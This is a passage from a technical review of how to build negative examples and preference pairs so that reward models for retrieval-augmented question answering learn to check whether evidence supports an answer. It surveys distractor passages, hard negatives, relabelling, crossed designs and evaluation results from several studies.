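Random passages are easy to obtain and almost never contain the answer by accident, but they are weak negatives because models recognise them easily. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested systems in which a language model assesses each passage before answering. When the distracting passages came from other questions, every version of the assessment raised the share of real evidence among the selected documents from under half to about three-quarters. Generated passages that asserted a plausible wrong answer were harder to separate from the evidence.

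Random passages often do little damage to answers, either. Cuconasu and colleagues found that random passages left answer quality intact, while passages related to the question reduced it. *MUDDLE* (2026), a test of how models cope with distracting documents, cites the same work for the surprising finding that some off-topic documents can help. In those tests, though, the model could ignore the random text. The rejected prompt instructs the model to use it, so the answer is almost certain to be bad, and for an obvious reason.

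An off-topic passage can be more informative if everything else stays the same. Lee and colleagues tested a technique that uses one during text generation, without any training. At each step, the technique compares each possible next word's probability given the right passage with its probability given a passage from another question. It then favours words that the right passage makes more likely. This raised the average score on counterfactual passages from 60.3 to 66.1 and lowered it by only 0.3 points on ordinary ones.

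A random passage is good enough here because the question, the model and the text written so far are the same on both sides, so any difference in the probabilities comes from the passage. GopherCite's fake-quotation pairs also had this advantage, but the pairs from Rosset and colleagues do not.

### Passages that resemble the question

Search engines rarely return passages as far off topic as the one about Paris. Their mistakes are usually passages that are on topic but don't answer the question. Researchers who train retrieval models call these hard negatives.

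Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, devised a way to measure how misleading one is. They gave a model a question $q$ and a single irrelevant passage $p$, and told it to reply NO-RESPONSE if the passage did not contain an answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

A score near 0 means that the model almost always identifies the passage as useless, and a score near 1 means that it almost always answers. Most passages scored near 0 or 1, and the same passages tended to distract different models.

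The irrelevant passages that a search system ranked highest were also the most distracting, and re-ranking the results with a second model made the top ones more so. Irrelevant passages that a good retriever ranks highly seem to mislead the answering model. This also matters for the relevant set, which Rosset and colleagues filled largely by rank. A high-ranking document that did not answer the question would have gone to ChatGPT as relevant evidence, and the only protection was the preferred prompt's advice to avoid irrelevant passages.

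Amiraz and colleagues also had a language model write four kinds of distracting passage. Some covered a closely related topic, some described a hypothetical case with a different answer, some mentioned a wrong answer to deny it, and some tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The related-topic passages distracted least and the tentative ones most. Models are apparently more likely to go wrong when a passage offers something that looks like an answer than when it only shares the question's subject.

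In one example, the question is which film has the song "On the Road Again". The answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. According to a generated passage, many people wrongly believe the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Falcon-3-3B, a small open-weight model, named that film, even though it was also given the correct passage and the misleading one included its own correction.

Across seven models, adding a highly distracting passage next to the correct one cut accuracy by about 6 to 11 percentage points, while a weakly distracting one cut it by at most about 5. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) found a similar pattern on the medical question set MedQA by altering one document at a time. Accuracy fell from 35.09% to 22.81% with a conflicting passage and to 24.56% with an adversarial one. Passages that negated a claim often did less harm.

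The length of the text also affects how much harm hard distractors do. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) varied the proportion of hard to easy distractors given to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of context, accuracy on Natural Questions was 87.0% when none of the distractors were hard, 72.5% when a tenth were, and 62.5% when four-fifths were. With 4,000 tokens, making a tenth of them hard made no visible difference. A developer who builds pairs from a few short passages may therefore see little of the accuracy loss that the same passages cause in a long document.

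Several of these tests included a correct passage, whereas ChatGPT had none when it wrote the rejected answers. Amiraz and colleagues expected distractors to cause many more errors when no correct passage is present. If so, the choice of passage would change what kind of answer the reward model learns to reject. Weak distractors should tend to produce off-topic replies or abstentions, while strong ones should tend to produce confident wrong answers on the right subject, which are much closer to the mistakes a reward model has to catch in use.

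### Writing near-misses to order

The collection may not contain a suitable hard negative, especially for an obscure question. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (2026) describes a way to write hard negatives instead. A language model first breaks the question down into separate requirements that a useful passage must meet. For each requirement, it plans a way for a passage to fail, and then it writes one passage for each plan.

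For the dough question, a passage has to be about dough, about rising and about the cause. A passage that fails only the last requirement might give the advice on warm kitchens, and one that fails only the first might explain why a soufflé rises. The method also matches the writing style of the real collection, which makes it harder for a model to spot the generated passages by their prose.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) uses a simpler prompt for a related purpose. The prompt asks for a long passage that is close to the problem in topic and style but must not make a different answer correct. This restriction is useful for building preference pairs because it keeps the passage unhelpful without making it a conflicting source that the answering model might reasonably believe.

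Near-misses like these make topic matching less effective, but they don't necessarily teach faithfulness. An answer about warm kitchens shares most of its vocabulary with the question, so the reward model has to detect that the answer gives no cause. This takes a finer judgement of relevance, but the model can still make it without reading a passage.

Training on distractors can even teach a model to ignore its passages. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, another small open-weight model, on 800 questions with five passages each. Half of the questions had one relevant passage and four highly distracting ones, and the other half had five distracting ones. The target was always the correct answer. On TriviaQA questions for which none of the supplied passages contained the answer, the model got 38.0% right before training, 36.9% after training on ordinary search results and 54.1% after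 training on the distractors.

When no passage contains the answer, the model has to answer from memory. Training with distractors had made it better at ignoring the passages. Training it to abstain on the same passages would presumably have taught it something quite different. This experiment trained an answering model, not a reward model, but the same caution applies to preference pairs. Harder passages make a shortcut less useful, but the behaviour the model learns still depends on the label.

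### Negatives that contain the answer

A passage used as a negative may actually answer the question, and this is more likely the closer the passage is to the question. MS MARCO is especially prone to this problem. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* that its human assessors looked at a few passages from a basic search system and picked the relevant ones, but did not mark the others as irrelevant. Researchers who train on the dataset generally treat every unlabelled passage as a negative, although nobody has judged most of them.

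Thakur and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for relevant passages mislabelled as negatives and GPT-4o to confirm them. They write that up to 56% of MS MARCO's training questions had at least one, although the counts in their table, 326,301 out of 485,823, come to 67%. Most of the affected questions had only one or two among about 25 negatives, so roughly one negative in twenty was mislabelled. Relabelling these passages as relevant improved the search models trained on the data.

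In *ARHN*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) checked each negative passage by asking a language model either to copy out a snippet that answered the question or to reply NO_ANSWER. They kept the passage as a negative only if the model replied NO_ANSWER. Using Qwen3-32B on up to ten negatives per question, they relabelled an average of 1.6 per question as relevant and dropped another 2.2 as doubtful.

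The query in one of their MS MARCO examples is about the "normal numbers" for glaucoma. The passage labelled relevant gives a normal eye pressure of 12 to 21 millimetres of mercury, and two supposed negatives give 10 to 21. An answer written from either negative would be as responsive as the preferred answer and as well supported by its source.

A pair like that can mislead the reward model. If both answers cover the same material, neither topic nor support can explain why one is preferred, but the prompts behind them still differ. One asked for a thorough answer and allowed remembered material, while the other confined the model to its passages. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to prefer fuller answers that include some remembered material over answers that keep strictly to the evidence.

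The irrelevant set of Rosset and colleagues probably contains fewer mistakes of this kind, because its passages came from below a similarity threshold. Both cleaning projects examined negatives that earlier researchers had picked for their closeness to the question. In Rosset and colleagues' human check, judges chose the answer from the irrelevant set 11% of the time. If they split evenly whenever the "irrelevant" passages were actually relevant, and otherwise always chose the answer from the relevant set, about 22% of the pairs would be mislabelled. Some of those choices surely had other causes, so the real share is likely to be lower.

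Developers who want harder negatives have to filter them. Amiraz and colleagues discarded any passage that contained the known answer, or from which a checking model could infer it. This is simple when the answer is the name of a film, but harder when the question is why dough rises, because a correct explanation can take many forms. The snippet test of Choi and colleagues doesn't require a known answer at that stage, so it would be easier to apply to long answers.

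The reliability of that test depends on the model that runs it. Qwen3-32B agreed only moderately with human judges about which negatives were mislabelled, scoring 0.373 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The smaller Qwen3-8B relabelled or dropped seven out of ten negatives. A retriever trained on the uncleaned data scored 0.508 on a standard set of search tests. Cleaning the data with Qwen3-32B raised the score to 0.521, while cleaning it with Qwen3-8B lowered the score to 0.501.

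## Adding pairs that test support as well as topic

A reward model may be able to pick the preferred answer without reading any passage, even when the rejected answer comes from a carefully filtered near-miss passage. If the question is why dough rises, for example, the model can simply pick the answer that explains it. Training the model to check whether the evidence supports an answer requires pairs in which the better answer can't be identified without reading the evidence.

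A pair tests support only if a reward model has to read the passage to rank the answers correctly. Answers A and B don't meet this condition, because the question alone is enough to prefer A. Answers A and D both answer the question and are both true, so knowing a lot about baking doesn't help to choose between them, and a cook may well prefer D. The only reason to rank A higher is that D adds a rising time that Passage R doesn't mention.

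D is also longer than A. From enough pairs like this one, a reward model could just learn to prefer the shorter answer. A developer could match the lengths by adding a supported sentence to A, such as "Gluten is a stretchy network of wheat proteins", but two differently worded answers will always differ in something besides support. It is safer to use the same answer with different passages.

### Crossing two passages with two answers

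Each of the two bread passages can go with either A or B, which gives four combinations.

| | Answer A (yeast and gas) | Answer B (the price of bread) |
|---|---|---|
| **With Passage R (yeast)** | On topic, supported | Off topic, unsupported |
| **With Passage O (prices)** | On topic, unsupported | Off topic, supported |

The relevant-versus-irrelevant pairs of Rosset and colleagues set A against B, so topic is enough to decide them.

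Comparing A with R against A with O, as in GopherCite's fake-quotation pairs, keeps the answer's length, style, confidence and truth the same on both sides. For a fixed question, we can write the reward model's score for passage $p$ and answer $a$ as a sum of three parts:

$$r(p, a) = f(p) + g(a) + h(p, a)$$

Here $f$ depends only on the passage, $g$ only on the answer, and $h$ on how the two fit together. When the answer stays fixed, the difference between the scores is

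$$r(R, A) - r(O, A) = f(R) - f(O) + h(R, A) - h(O, A)$$

The term $g(A)$ cancels in the difference between the two rewards. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only this difference, so the pair can't train the reward model to prefer any particular wording in the answer.

However, the reward model could still rely on $f$. It could learn to reward a passage about yeast whenever the question is about dough, regardless of the answer. A developer can prevent this by using the other column of the table. O supports B and R does not, so the developer can add a pair in which B with O beats B with R. A model that relied on $f$ alone would have to score R above O for one pair and O above R for the other. It can only get both right by learning something about how passages and answers fit together.

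What the reward model learns may still be crude. A and R both mention yeast, and B and O both mention wages, so it could get every preference in the table right by matching subjects. To train it to check claims, a developer needs a replacement passage that shares the answer's subject but lacks the fact that the answer needs. For example, the developer could replace R's sentence about yeast with one about kneading and leave the sentence about gluten alone. The passage would still be about dough and mention gluten trapping gas, but it would no longer show where the gas comes from.

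Zhang and colleagues built passages this way to test answering models, changing as little as possible apart from the key information. Many models had difficulty responding correctly to the changes. On average across the test's four parts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 48.7% of the time when the passage was insufficient, and declined to answer only 8.7% of the time when it was sufficient. Passages edited like this would work well in preference pairs, although they did not train a reward model on them.

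The same crossing works with other kinds of context. Pitis (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, points out that in earlier datasets the better answer in a given context was usually the better answer in general, so a model could do well while ignoring the context. The paper introduces "preference reversal" data to separate context-specific quality from general quality. Existing preference models did better with the added context but didn't fully use it, and a reward model fine-tuned to judge context-specific preferences did so better than GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B.

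A reversal is awkward to set up with A and B because, if the only passage is O, the developer has to choose between a true answer without support and a supported answer that is useless. A sensible system would say that the passage doesn't explain why dough rises. Replacing B with an abstention like this gives the bottom row of the table a reasonable preferred answer.

### Prompt Generate Train and its orderings

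*Prompt Generate Train (PGT)* (Krishna, 2023) proposes a reward model trained on crossed pairs with abstentions, but reports no experiments. The goal is a cheap model, with fewer than ten billion parameters, that answers questions about a company's private documents and indicates when they don't contain the answer.

Nobody has to label the training data by hand:

1. GPT-4 writes a small set of questions and answers from randomly chosen passages. Flan-T5 XXL, an open model from Google, uses these as examples and writes many more.
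2. A filter keeps a question only if a search for it finds the original passage, and if a model answering from the search results gives much the same answer. The model that wrote the question and answer must also have been confident enough.
3. For each remaining question, the retriever fetches the best-matching text, and software removes the parts that the original answer came from.
4. A language model explains why the question can't be answered from what is left.

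Every question then has a matching passage with an answer and a mismatched passage with an abstention. The retriever ranked the mismatched passage highly, so it is related to the question, but it doesn't contain the answer. For the dough question it might be advice about warm kitchens, and the abstention might read, "The passage recommends where to leave dough but does not explain why it rises." Krishna then swaps the passages to get two more combinations, the answer with the mismatched passage and the abstention with the matching one.

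| | The answer | The abstention |
|---|---|---|
| **With the matching passage** | Supported answer | Needless abstention |
| **With the mismatched passage** | Unsupported answer | Proper abstention |

The paper lists four orderings for the reward model to learn:

- The supported answer beats the unsupported answer.
- The supported answer beats the proper abstention.
- The proper abstention beats the unsupported answer.
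- The proper abstention beats the supported answer.

This list can't be right, because it ranks the supported answer both above and below the proper abstention. It also leaves out the needless abstention altogether. Suppose a developer trained on the list as printed. If $d$ is the supported answer's lead over the proper abstention, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry function that turns a lead into a probability, the two conflicting orderings contribute

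$$-\log \sigma(d) - \log \sigma(-d)$$

to the quantity that training minimises. Its lowest point is at $d = 0$, so training would only push the two scores together.

The loss function printed just below the list doesn't match it. The loss requires the supported answer to score higher than the *needless* abstention, not the proper one. This change removes the contradiction, but the proper abstention still has to score higher than the supported answer. Taken literally, the loss gives the highest score to declining a question when the evidence is missing.

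These are probably misprints. Krishna writes the mismatched passage as $p'$ and the abstention as $a'$. Removing one prime from the second ordering and adding one to the fourth makes the set consistent, so that the supported answer and the proper abstention each rank above the unsupported answer and the needless abstention. The later formula for training the answering model also seems to contain an error, since minimising it as written would lower the reward.

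The errors matter more for some uses than for others. When an answering model is given one passage, the scores only need to rank replies to that passage correctly. The supported answer must score higher than a needless abstention when the passage matches the question, and the proper abstention must score higher than an unsupported answer when it doesn't. The printed loss includes both comparisons, but the printed list includes only the second, so training on the list would not directly teach the reward model to score needless abstentions lower.

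Ranking proper abstentions above supported answers would be a problem in a system that compared scores across passages. For example, an answering model that chose its own passages, as WebGPT did, could earn a high reward by finding useless passages and declining to answer.

With the corrected orderings, the reward model can't rely on the phrase "cannot answer", because it wins with one passage and loses with the other. The reward model can't rely on the answer's length or style for the same reason. But the software that finds mismatched passages removes the text that the answer came from without checking whether other documents also contain the answer. If a second document explained yeast just as well, the reward model would learn to prefer an abstention even when the evidence supports an answer. Asking a model to explain *why* the question can't be answered makes this worse, because the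 instruction assumes that it can't.

Krishna doesn't specify the number of examples and treats the ratio of mismatched to matching examples as adjustable, with more mismatched ones for a more cautious system. The results may be sensitive to this ratio. When Zhang and colleagues trained answering models on different mixtures, more examples of answering led to more unsupported answers, and more examples of abstaining led to more needless abstentions.

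### Corrupting the claims in a good answer

Swapping passages gives the reward model examples of answers that are unsupported as a whole, but no direct examples of a single unsupported claim in an otherwise good answer, as in Answer D. To create those, a developer can keep the passage and change one claim in the answer so that the passage no longer supports it.

Rosset and colleagues made their truthfulness pairs by giving ChatGPT an open-book answer and asking it, in a single prompt, to break the answer into separate claims, make each one false but believable, and rejoin them into fluent prose. Going claim by claim was the best method they found, partly because models otherwise resisted writing false statements. They started from open-book answers because these contained more facts to corrupt. The training set has one corrupted answer for each of 50,000 Stack Exchange questions.

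An altered version of Answer A might say that yeast gives off oxygen, which the starch traps. This version is on topic and about as long as A, but R contradicts it.

Human judges often failed to prefer the sound answer. The figures below come from 556 pairs of each type.

| Sound answer compared with the corrupted one | People preferred the sound answer | GPT-4 preferred the sound answer |
|---|---|---|
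| ChatGPT's open-book answer | 74.5% | 93.2% |
| ChatGPT's closed-book answer | 71.9% | 89.7% |
| Most upvoted human answer | 61.0% | 87.2% |

People chose a deliberately false answer over the forum's best one in nearly 40% of cases. The judges were giving an overall preference. They also preferred ChatGPT's ordinary answers to the top human ones 57% of the time, so they may have been rewarding ChatGPT's style. Under their own 70% rule, the researchers should have dropped this type.

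For corrupted answers, though, low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the labels are bad. If ChatGPT did falsify the claims, the sound answer is better whether or not a judge notices. Some of the pairs people got wrong may be the most useful for training because the errors are hard to see, and a cut-off based on human preference would tend to remove them.

The researchers tested each reward model with relevant passages in its input. Adding the truthfulness pairs to the training mixture raised accuracy on relevant-versus-irrelevant pairs from 54.5% to 87.7%, although the model had not yet trained on any such pairs. But accuracy fell from 69.5% to 22.8% on pairs that compared an open-book answer with a closed-book one. The model now preferred the answer written without evidence more than three-quarters of the time, even with the evidence in its input.

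Rosset and colleagues don't explain this drop. The corrupted answers began as open-book answers and may have kept their style and citations, so the model could have learned to associate those features with falsehood. Every mixture also had the same number of training steps, so adding one type of pair meant less training on the others. Accuracy recovered to 73.7% once the mixture also included the relevant-versus-irrelevant pairs.

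The biggest shortcut here is for the reward model to rely on memory. If it knows some chemistry, it can reject "yeast gives off oxygen" without reading R. ChatGPT also rewrote only the rejected answer, which may have left traces in the prose. A developer could address this by having ChatGPT take apart and rejoin the preferred answer too, without changing its claims. The memory shortcut is harder to remove because the method introduces only false claims, so it would never produce Answer D, whose extra sentence is true but absent from the passage.

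### Reusing entailment data

Researchers in natural language processing had been collecting examples of supported and unsupported claims for years before anyone trained a reward model on them. Each example in an entailment dataset has a premise, a hypothesis and a label showing whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). SNLI, one of the best-known of these datasets, has about 570,000 examples.

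With Passage R as the premise, the three labels could look like this:

- *Entailed:* "Yeast produces a gas in dough."
- *Contradicted:* "Yeast absorbs carbon dioxide from dough."
- *Neutral:* "Dough doubles in size in about an hour."

The neutral hypothesis is the unsupported claim from Answer D. A developer can make a preference pair from two hypotheses that share a premise, using an entailed one as the preferred answer and a contradicted or neutral one as the rejected answer.

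In *A Grounded Preference Model for LLM Alignment*, Naseem, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether good preference data about grounding could be produced without labels from people or large proprietary models. They trained a reward model on existing entailment data and synthetic pairs of their own, then used it to train Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight answering model. GPT-4 rated Mistral's new answers as much better grounded.

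Neutral examples are valuable because they separate support from truth. But many hypotheses were written to fit an assigned label. A writer who needs a contradiction can add "not" or "nobody", and a reward model can learn to give those words lower scores regardless of the premise. Using the same hypothesis with two premises, one that entails it and one that doesn't, would remove this clue in the same way as the crossed design.

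Entailment data also contains no questions. A reward model trained only on it would not learn to score A with R above B with O, because R entails A and O entails B. It would need other pairs to learn relevance. The hypotheses are usually single sentences, so the model also gets little training in finding one unsupported claim in a paragraph of supported ones.

### Letting memory into the answer

Unsupported claims often come from the answering model's own memory. *RAC* (Kebir, Guigue and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to produce such claims on purpose. Its system writes the clarifying questions that a search tool asks when a request is ambiguous. If someone asks when the new season of *Family Guy* comes out, and the retrieved passage covers only season 15, the system shouldn't ask whether they mean season 17.

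The researchers trained two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a grounded one that received the request and the retrieved passages and an ungrounded one that received only the request. To write a rejected question, they drew each token from the ungrounded version with probability $\alpha$ and from the grounded version otherwise. The question is nearly faithful to the passages when $\alpha$ is low, and more of it comes from the model's memory as $\alpha$ rises.

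For the dough question, this method could produce an answer very close to Answer D. The grounded version would supply the points about yeast and gluten, and the ungrounded version might add a rising time that the model had learned from recipes.

Kebir and colleagues trained the question-writing model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. They don't state how many pairs they made. On four datasets, a support checker's score was 1.1 to 2.6 points out of 100 higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated 30% to 72% of the comparisons as ties, depending on the dataset, and preferred the preference-trained model more often in the rest. The difference was statistically significant on three of the datasets. The paper describes some of these wins as more than twofold, but the largest ratio in its results is about 1.4.

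The gains are small, and they depend on the quality of the negatives. In a further test, the researchers replaced the ungrounded version with the original Llama model, which had never learned to write clarifying questions, as the source of negatives. On ClariQ, one of the four datasets, the support checker's score fell to 50.8, compared with 52.4 for the model trained on the better negatives and 51.3 for the model with no preference training. The original model's output often didn't look like a clarifying question, so the pairs taught little about faithfulness. SelfCite's randomly shifted citations failed in a similar way.

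Even in the better pairs, a model may be able to use the form of the text as a shortcut. Kebir and colleagues recommend a middling $\alpha$, but their main results use 0.7. In their sample outputs about a skin condition at the corners of the mouth, the text at 0.7 is "What works to treat this", which sounds like a user's question rather than a search tool's. At 0.8, the output is a list of household items that includes an old razor blade. A model could reject either output without looking at a passage.

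The labels are also only probably right, because nobody checks whether the text written from memory is missing from the passages. For example, the model wrote answer C entirely from memory, but C agrees with R on every point. If C were the rejected answer in a pair, the reward model would learn to give a supported answer a lower score. Running a support checker on the rejected texts would catch some of these cases.

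### Sorting models' answers to existing questions

A developer can collect errors that models make on their own instead of manufacturing them. In *RAGferee*, Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues (2025) turned MS MARCO into preference pairs by having many models answer its questions and then sorting the answers.

They began with about 800,000 questions, each with ten short passages, some of which people had marked as contributing to the answer. They set aside the 38% of questions already labelled as having no answer, because these seemed too easy. Then they tried to match each passage's web address to a full document in a newer collection. If any contributing passage had no match, they relabelled the question as unanswerable. These relabelled questions are harder tests of abstention because the remaining documents are often on the right subject.

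The researchers drew a varied sample of 50,000 questions from the roughly 500,000 that remained. A tenth of the sampled questions were unanswerable. Models from seven families, including Qwen, Mistral and Phi, wrote answers using the retrieved documents. DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, labelled each answer for relevance (which the researchers call eligibility), faithfulness to the documents (factuality), and whether it abstained appropriately.

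| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answerable question** | Relevant and faithful | Either irrelevant, or relevant but unfaithful |
| **Unanswerable question** | Abstains | Tries to answer |

The final set has 5,000 pairs, 500 of which involve unanswerable questions. Coman and colleagues used 4,000 for training and split the rest between development and testing. They also balanced how often each model's answers won and lost, so that the reward model couldn't do well by recognising Qwen's prose. Reward models trained on this small set beat much larger models on *ContextualJudgeBench*.

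The relevant but unfaithful answers are the valuable ones. Answer D would belong among them, and so would Answer C if its documents didn't cover yeast. In both cases, a model made the error without being prompted to. The irrelevant answers test only topic, so the balance between the two kinds affects what the reward model learns.

When the rejected answers contain natural errors, the two answers in a pair can differ in length, detail and tone, which can't happen when both sides use the same answer. The preferred and rejected answers may come from different models, and balancing how often each model supplies them doesn't remove these differences within each pair. If unfaithful answers tend to be longer, the reward model can still learn to prefer short ones.

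More seriously, every label depends on DeepSeek-V3. If it tends to accept true statements that the documents don't contain, the reward model will learn to accept them too. DeepSeek-V3 also labelled the 500 test pairs, so testing on them can't reveal the mistake. Coman and colleagues acknowledge the possible bias and suggest using several labelling models, but they did not compare the labels with human judgements.

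The "unanswerable" label may also be wrong for some questions, because it is based on a missing web page rather than a reading of the remaining documents. Thakur and colleagues showed that MS MARCO has many relevant passages that nobody marked, so the remaining documents probably still answer some of these questions. A pair built from such a question could teach the reward model to prefer abstaining even when the documents contain an answer.

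Franzone, Noël and colleagues applied this approach to law in *Building Reward Models for Grounded Legal Reasoning*. They made preference pairs from legal question-answering tests, covering whether a question is answerable and whether an answer is faithful, complete and legally correct. Training on these pairs improved their judge models by up to 25.5 percentage points over general-purpose judges, especially when retrieval had not found enough information. Separating faithfulness from legal correctness makes sense because a model may correctly remember a rule that the supplied documents don't state.

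### What each kind of negative can teach

A reward model learns to rely on a passage over its own memory only from pairs that memory would get wrong or leave undecided. Suitable negatives include true claims that the passage lacks and an unchanged answer paired with a different passage. False claims about familiar facts don't qualify, however convincing they are. Since no single kind of negative covers every case, a developer would need a mixture, probably with fewer off-topic answers than Rosset and colleagues used.

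| Rejected item | Topic match | Claim support | Passage over memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer written from an off-topic passage | Yes | Little | No |
| Same answer, with a random passage | Yes, between answer and passage | Little | Yes, but only at the level of topic |
| Same answer, with a near-miss passage | Little | Yes | Yes |
| Abstention or answer, whichever doesn't suit the passage | Little | Yes, for the answer as a whole | Yes |
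| Answer with corrupted claims | No | Yes, if the errors are hard to spot from memory | Only for unfamiliar facts |
| Contradicted claim from entailment data | No | Yes | Only for unfamiliar facts |
| Neutral claim from entailment data | No | Yes | Yes, if the claim is true |
| Text partly written from memory | No | Yes, if the added details are really unsupported | Yes, if those details are true |
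| Model's own irrelevant answer | Yes | Little | No |
| Model's own relevant but unfaithful answer | No | Yes, if the labels are sound | Yes, if the answer is true |

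## Training the reward model and testing whether it uses the evidence

A reward model can rank a preference pair correctly by checking claims against a passage or just by matching topics, and its accuracy may be the same either way. To find out which it does, a developer has to change the evidence and see how the scores change. Rosset and colleagues ran one such test, and later work on other reward models shows why a single test is not enough.

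### One number for each answer

Rosset and colleagues built their main reward model from Flan-T5 base, a small open language model with about 220 million parameters. They join the question, any evidence passages and the answer into one sequence of up to 2,048 tokens, with at most 256 for the question. The model processes the whole sequence at once, so it can relate any word of the answer to any word of the passages. Each input contains only one answer, and the model gives it a single score.

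The same model can score an answer with passages or from the question alone, which makes it easy to measure what the passages add. The paper does not give the share of training examples that included passages, which matters because a reward model can learn to check whether evidence supports an answer only from examples that include evidence.

### What the loss rewards

During training, the model scores both answers in a pair, and a loss function measures how far the two scores are from the desired order. Rosset and colleagues used a margin loss:

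$$\mathcal{L} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - [f(x^+) - f(x^-)]\bigr)$$

Here $f(x^+)$ is the preferred answer's score, $f(x^-)$ is the rejected answer's score, and $m$ is the margin by which the preferred answer should lead. If $m$ is 0.25 and the scores are 0.40 and 0.30, the lead is 0.10 and the loss is 0.15. Training then pushes the scores further apart. Once the lead reaches 0.25, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training.

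Like most reward models, WebGPT's was trained with the logistic loss instead, $-\log \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's and $\sigma$ is the Bradley–Terry function.

| Preferred answer's lead | Margin loss ($m$ = 0.25) | Logistic loss | Predicted preference under the logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 38% |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 52% |
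| 0.25 | 0 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.31 | 73% |
| 3.00 | 0 | 0.05 | 95% |

The logistic loss shrinks as the lead grows but never reaches zero. Under this loss, a lead of 1 always means a predicted 73% probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred, whereas a lead under the margin loss doesn't correspond to a probability.

Suppose a reward model can already score Answer A, on yeast, 0.25 above Answer B, on Parisian bread prices, by matching topics. Under the margin loss, this pair no longer trains the model to use Passage R. The logistic loss still pushes the scores apart, but only weakly, in proportion to $1 - \sigma(d)$, where $d$ is the lead. This factor is 0.27 at a lead of 1 and 0.05 at a lead of 3. Changing the loss therefore won't do much to make easy pairs teach the model to check whether a passage supports an answer. With the margin loss, though, these pairs stop affecting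 training, which leaves more of it for pairs that the model hasn't yet separated.

### Margins from votes and from GPT-4

The margin can differ from pair to pair. For answers that people wrote on Stack Exchange, Rosset and colleagues set it to the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of upvotes. An answer with 100 upvotes should score 1 point higher than one with 10, and an answer with 20 upvotes should score 0.30 points higher than one with 10.

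ChatGPT's answers had no votes, so pairs that included them got a fixed margin of 0.25, about what a human answer would get if it had 1.8 times as many votes as its rival. Every relevant-versus-irrelevant pair therefore had the same margin, whether the rejected answer discussed Parisian wages or explained kneading almost adequately.

The researchers also tried basing the margins on GPT-4's scores, with a seven-billion-parameter reward model built from Llama. GPT-4 read all the answers to a question together, criticised each one and then scored it from 1 to 100. The researchers dropped pairs whose scores differed by less than five points and derived the margins from the rest.

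This did not help on the evidence pairs. With the relevant passages in the input, accuracy on relevant-versus-irrelevant pairs was 94.8%, compared with 97.1% for the same model with fixed margins. But the fixed-margin model's scores suggested that it had overfitted to the length and style of ChatGPT's prose, and the researchers thought finer scores could guard against this.

A margin gives no more information than the label about why one answer was preferred. GPT-4 could give Answer D a higher score than Answer A because the rising time is useful, or a lower one because Passage R doesn't mention it. A developer who cares mainly about support could instead base the margin on the number of unsupported claims, but this would need a reliable support checker.

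### Accuracy with and without the passages

Rosset and colleagues trained six versions of the 220-million-parameter model for 16,000 steps each, adding one type of pair with every version. They tested each version on held-out pairs from about 4,800 MS MARCO questions, with and without the relevant passages in the input. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each version ranked correctly.

| Training pairs | Relevant vs. irrelevant, no passages | Relevant vs. irrelevant, with passages | Open-book vs. closed-book, no passages | Open-book vs. closed-book, with passages |
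|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 30.9 | 19.4 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| + answers to related questions | 52.8 | 20.2 | 77.7 | 53.9 |
| + open-book answers | 82.3 | 54.5 | 76.4 | 69.5 |
| + corrupted answers | 76.0 | 87.7 | 71.3 | 22.8 |
| + relevant vs. irrelevant | 91.4 | 98.4 | 55.1 | 73.7 |
| + merged answers | 92.8 | 98.1 | 53.4 | 79.0 |

The model trained only on votes did worse than guessing on the relevant-versus-irrelevant pairs, and it did even worse when shown the passages. Rosset and colleagues attribute the model's general failings to noisy votes, the difference in style between human and ChatGPT answers, and the lack of truly off-topic answers on Stack Exchange.

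Most of the task can be solved without seeing a passage. After training on relevant-versus-irrelevant pairs, the model beat guessing by 48 percentage points with the passages and by 41 points without them. Topic may not explain all 41 points, because the held-out pairs came from the same two prompts as the training pairs and probably had the same differences in polish and detail.

Adding these pairs to the training mixture raised accuracy by 15.4 points without the passages and by 10.7 points with them. Accuracy with the passages was already 87.7% and had little room to rise, so the smaller gain there doesn't mean the model learned almost nothing about evidence. Showing the passages cut the error rate by about half before the new pairs were added (from 24.0% to 12.3%) and by about four-fifths afterwards (from 8.6% to 1.6%). The passages clearly affected the scores, but we can't tell from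 these pairs whether the model checked any claims or just used the passages as a second description of the topic.

The open-book and closed-book answers make a better test because both address the question. On this test, training on the relevant-versus-irrelevant pairs lowered the model's accuracy without passages from 71.3% to 55.1%, close to guessing, and raised its accuracy with passages from 22.8% to 73.7%. The final version scored 25.6 points higher with the passages in its input than without them. This is the paper's strongest evidence that a reward model trained on such pairs uses the passages.

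The reward model could still be using the evidence in a shallow way. ChatGPT wrote the open-book answers from the passages and probably reused some of their wording. A reward model that counted shared phrases would prefer those answers whether or not the passages supported them. In the bread example, it would score Answer A above Answer C, which was written from memory, even though Passage R supports both.

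The gain from supplying passages also disappeared in the larger model. The seven-billion-parameter version with fixed margins ranked 74.3% of these pairs correctly without passages and 72.1% with them. It may have learned enough in training to rank the answers without the passages, or it may have detected differences in style that the smaller model missed.

### Rankings of passages and people's preferences

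Rosset and colleagues also used their reward models as search engines. For each of about 6,900 MS MARCO questions, a model scored 1,000 passages from a keyword search as though they were answers. They measured the results by mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Each question gets 100 points if the relevant passage comes first, 50 if it comes second, 33 if third and so on, and MRR is the average over all the questions.

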